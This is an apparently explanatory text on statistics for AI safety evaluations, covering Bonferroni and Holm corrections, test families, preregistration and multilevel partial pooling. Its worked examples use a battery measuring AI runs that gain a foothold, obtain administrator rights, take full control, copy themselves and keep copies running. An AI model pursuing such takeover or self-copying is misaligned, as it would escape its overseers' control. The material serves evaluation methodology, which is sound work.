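*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects mainly that the correction makes the interpretation of one finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. In the reference battery, administrator rights has a p-value of 0.0094. If the evaluator publishes only the three takeover tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 and the stage is flagged. If the same report also covers the three self-copying tests, the threshold is 0.0083 and the stage is not flagged, even though the evidence about administrator rights is the same.

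Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, similarly object to doubting a finding because of its context rather than the methods that produced it. But context matters if it determined which finding readers saw. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, discuss a study of about 2,000 people which reported that very attractive parents have more daughters than other parents (52% against 44%, p = 0.015). They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could plausibly have made by splitting the five-point attractiveness scale elsewhere or using other waves of the survey. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025, which the result does not meet.

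The relevant family there includes comparisons the researcher may never have run. AI evaluators have similar freedom. A single test has 12 versions if there are three ways to score runs that involve cheating and four possible limits on the number of attempts.

A sensible rule is to form one family for each claim or decision. Tests belong together if a false rejection in any of them would make the claim false or the decision wrong. If a flag on any of the six stages would stop a release, the six tests are one family. If separate teams decide about network attacks and self-copying, the evaluator can treat the chains as two families and control each at 5%, but the chance of at least one false flag in the two together can then approach 10%. (A claim that all the failures are absent needs no correction, as the clearing tests showed.)

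The evaluator has to define the families before seeing the data. Otherwise they could keep any doubtful flag by putting it in a family of its own, where it needs no correction. The report can still include tests added later if the evaluator labels them as exploratory and treats them as leads to confirm on fresh runs. Preregistration prevents the evaluator from choosing among versions of a test, but it doesn't reduce the number of false findings among the planned tests.

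*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices needs that a user has implied but not stated. One of its three measures, Recovery, records whether the model adds something useful after the user has said that the task is finished. Using results from 16 models, the paper calculates the correlation for each of the 36 pairs among these three measures and six existing benchmarks.

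| Correlations | Number | Significant, uncorrected | Significant, BH | Significant, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with existing benchmarks | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All pairs | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |

Holm's procedure stopped after 26 rejections, at a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The three Recovery correlations that were significant only before correction must therefore have p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. If the family had contained only Recovery's six correlations, the first threshold would have been 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and one or more of the three might have remained significant. Fifteen of the 36 pairs compare existing benchmarks with one another and provide no evidence about what Recovery measures.

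Harfi and colleagues want to show that Recovery differs from the existing benchmarks, and they cite the lack of significant correlations after Holm's correction as support. But a stricter correction leaves fewer correlations significant, which makes their conclusion easier to reach. With 16 models, even a true correlation of 0.5 would meet the 0.005 threshold only about 20% of the time. Their direct comparison is better evidence. The existing benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.83 with one another, while Recovery has an average correlation of 0.51 with them, and the 95% interval for the gap is 0.08 to 0.57.

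### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI evaluation is much less specific about statistics than the guidance for drug trials. Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals and mitigate the errors of language-model judges. Arawjo adds that such calls often don't recommend methods.

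Reporting a confidence interval for each result doesn't solve the multiple testing problem. If a report contains fifty 95% intervals, an average of 2.5 will miss the true value, and a reader who looks for the most alarming interval is more likely to pick one of those than a reader who picks one at random.

The closest thing to an official position on multiplicity comes from researchers at AISI. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) state that evaluators who run several separate t-tests need to correct their p-values, by controlling either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, but need no correction if they estimate everything in one multilevel model. HiBayES is a research paper with a software package, and evaluators don't have to follow it.

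### Partial pooling

A multilevel model estimates many related quantities together and uses each estimate to improve the others. Gelman and colleagues propose using one instead of correcting for multiple tests. They doubt that a null such as "these two groups are exactly equal" is ever true, so they worry less about false rejections than about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong. Their argument applies well to comparisons between AI models, but it is weaker for a null such as "the rate is at most 10%", which covers a range of values and can easily be true.

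The model assumes that the true values for the different categories are themselves spread around a common average. An estimate far from that average is then probably partly luck, so the model pulls it back, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. Let y be a category's observed distance from the average, s the standard error of y, and τ the standard deviation of the true values across categories. If the average and τ are known,

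estimate = y · τ²/(τ² + s²), with standard deviation s · τ/√(τ² + s²).

For example, a category's failure rate is 10 points above average with a standard error of 4, which is 2.5 standard errors. If the spread between categories is 3 points, the estimate shrinks to 10 · 9/25 = 3.6 points above average with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is 1.5 standard deviations. With a larger spread, the estimate would shrink less.

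| True spread between categories | Estimate | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 points | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 points | 8.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The formula does not include the number of categories. Adding categories makes the estimate of the spread more precise, but it does not automatically make each finding harder to reach, as it does under Bonferroni. This partly answers the complaint that a finding should not depend on how many other tests were run.

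Gelman and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew true effects for the schools, added noise with standard errors of 9 to 18 points, and compared all 28 pairs of schools.

| True spread | Analysis | Pairs significantly different | Of these, correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate tests, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
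| 5 points | Partial pooling | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate tests, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Partial pooling | 3% | 96% |

At the smaller spread, separate tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of repetitions, compared with 5% for partial pooling. Each set of 28 separate tests produced on average about 1.2 correct claims and 0.7 with the wrong sign. Partial pooling produced about 0.12 correct claims and 0.02 with the wrong sign, so it avoided nearly all the wrong claims but missed nine-tenths of the correct ones.

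The simulation has two limitations. It compares partial pooling only with uncorrected tests, so it doesn't show that pooling outperforms Holm's procedure or BH. It also draws the true effects from a normal distribution, exactly as the model assumes. On real data, pooling can detect more differences than a correction does. When Gelman and colleagues compared the average mathematics scores of American states, their model supported more confident claims than a false discovery rate correction did, because the differences between states are large relative to the noise.

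### Pooling in AI evaluations

The basic model in HiBayES assumes that the log-odds of each domain's success rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a normal distribution across domains. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its estimated success rates are 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, close to the raw averages because so many items leave little noise to correct.

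Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Arawjo is more cautious, saying that such models are hard to fit to small evaluation samples. His package reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items.

When samples are small, the prior, which is the assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data, has a large influence on the estimates. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains is concentrated on values of about 0.1 in log-odds, but thousands of items easily override it. Suppose instead that a hazard category has 12 failures in 50 runs, or 24%, and the average across categories is 10%. The model shrinks the estimate to about 11% if the spread is 0.1, but only to about 22% if the spread is 1. An evaluator who copied this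 prior into a small safety battery could therefore make a bad category look almost average. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is subjective. They recommend simulating data from the prior to check that it is reasonable, and point out that stating it openly lets others criticise it.

Their rule for comparing two models also needs care. It counts two models as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap. For independent estimates with equal standard errors, this requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the difference instead of the usual 1.96, about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. But the rule also counts two models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If one model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and another on 3 of 20, the first interval runs from about 8% to 12% and the second from about 5% to 35%. The rule would treat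 these models as equivalent even though the second might fail three times as often. With less data, the rule is more likely to find equivalence, whereas a proper equivalence test becomes harder to pass.

Other evaluators have used pooling for different purposes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools information across a benchmark's items to decide when further runs are unnecessary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, compared people who could use a language model with people who had only the internet. It pooled the success rates of five laboratory tasks, after checking that the pooled model predicted held-out results better than one that treated the tasks separately.

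Pooling guards against false positives from multiple testing only for the estimates that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, applies no correction because it says its multilevel model makes one unnecessary. The model pools through its random effects, which shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions but not the differences between laypeople, scientists and language models. If a study tests many such differences, the usual argument for correction still applies.

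### Stages in a multilevel model

An evaluator can build implications between stages into such a model by estimating conditional success rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a run gains a foothold, q₂ the probability that a run with a foothold obtains administrator rights, and q₃ the probability that a run with administrator rights takes full control. The true rates for the three stages are then

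θ₁ = q₁, θ₂ = q₁ · q₂ and θ₃ = q₁ · q₂ · q₃.

No q can exceed 1, so the rates cannot rise from one stage to the next. The model gives zero probability to every combination of failures that the implications rule out, without the evaluator having to list them.

For the reference battery, the table starts from a prior in which every value of each conditional rate is equally likely.

| Stage | Successes among runs that reached the previous stage | Probability that the true rate exceeds 10% |
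|---|---|---|
| A1 Foothold | 12 of 50 | 99.9% |
| A2 Administrator rights | 11 of 12 | 99% |
| A3 Full control | 10 of 11 | 96% |
| B1 Server | 10 of 50 | 99% |
| B2 Copy made | 9 of 10 | 95% |
| B3 Copy kept running | 8 of 9 | 82% |

These probabilities are easier to interpret than p-values, but they depend on the prior. The prior used here makes late stages unlikely, since a run has to pass three uncertain steps to reach the last one. Before any data, it gives a 40% chance that the rate for B3, the third stage, exceeds 10%. After the eight successes in 50 runs, that chance rises to 82%. If the evaluator instead treats every overall rate for B3 as equally likely, the chance is 90% before the data and 94% after.

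The conditional rates can also be pooled across stages or attack chains, which helps when few runs reach the later stages. But if one stage is unusually hard, pooling may make the estimated success rate of the whole attack too high. For example, if only three runs reach that stage and all three fail, pooling raises its estimated success rate towards that of the other stages.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* uses a simpler model of stages. For each task, it records the furthest step each participant completed and estimates a single odds ratio for getting further with a language model than with the internet alone. This replaces a separate test for every step with one comparison per task, but it assumes that the language model changes the odds by the same factor at every step. That assumption would fail if the language model helped people only with the last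 step.

### What pooling gives up

Partial pooling does not guarantee a familywise error rate. In the simulation of eight schools, the share of repetitions with at least one significant difference happened to be 5%, but the method does not keep it at that level. When the true differences were larger, more pairs differed significantly, as they should. An evaluator who needs a guaranteed limit on false flags still needs a procedure that provides one.

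Rare, isolated failures are a more serious problem for safety work. Suppose 49 of 50 categories have the same failure rate and one is 10 points higher, with standard errors of 4 points. The standard deviation of the true rates is then only 1.4 points. A normal model with that spread shrinks an observed excess of 10 points to about 1.1. The category's observed rate has to be about 5 standard errors above average before the model gives a 95% probability that its true rate is above average. That happens less than 1% of the time, whereas Bonferroni detects an effect of about this size 28% of the time.

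The model fails here because such an outlier is almost impossible under a normal distribution with a small spread. A distribution with heavier tails shrinks extreme values less, and Gelman and colleagues mention one such prior in a reanalysis of the study of attractive parents. But a single outlier among 50 categories gives little information about how heavy the tails should be, so the evaluator has to largely assume this.

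The evaluator also has to decide which categories to pool, which raises the question of families again. A high rate of helping with fraud will look less unusual if the evaluator pools fraud with other cybercrimes that the model often assists than if they pool it with categories that the model nearly always refuses. Pooling is easiest to defend for categories that the evaluator would have expected, before seeing the results, to have similar rates.
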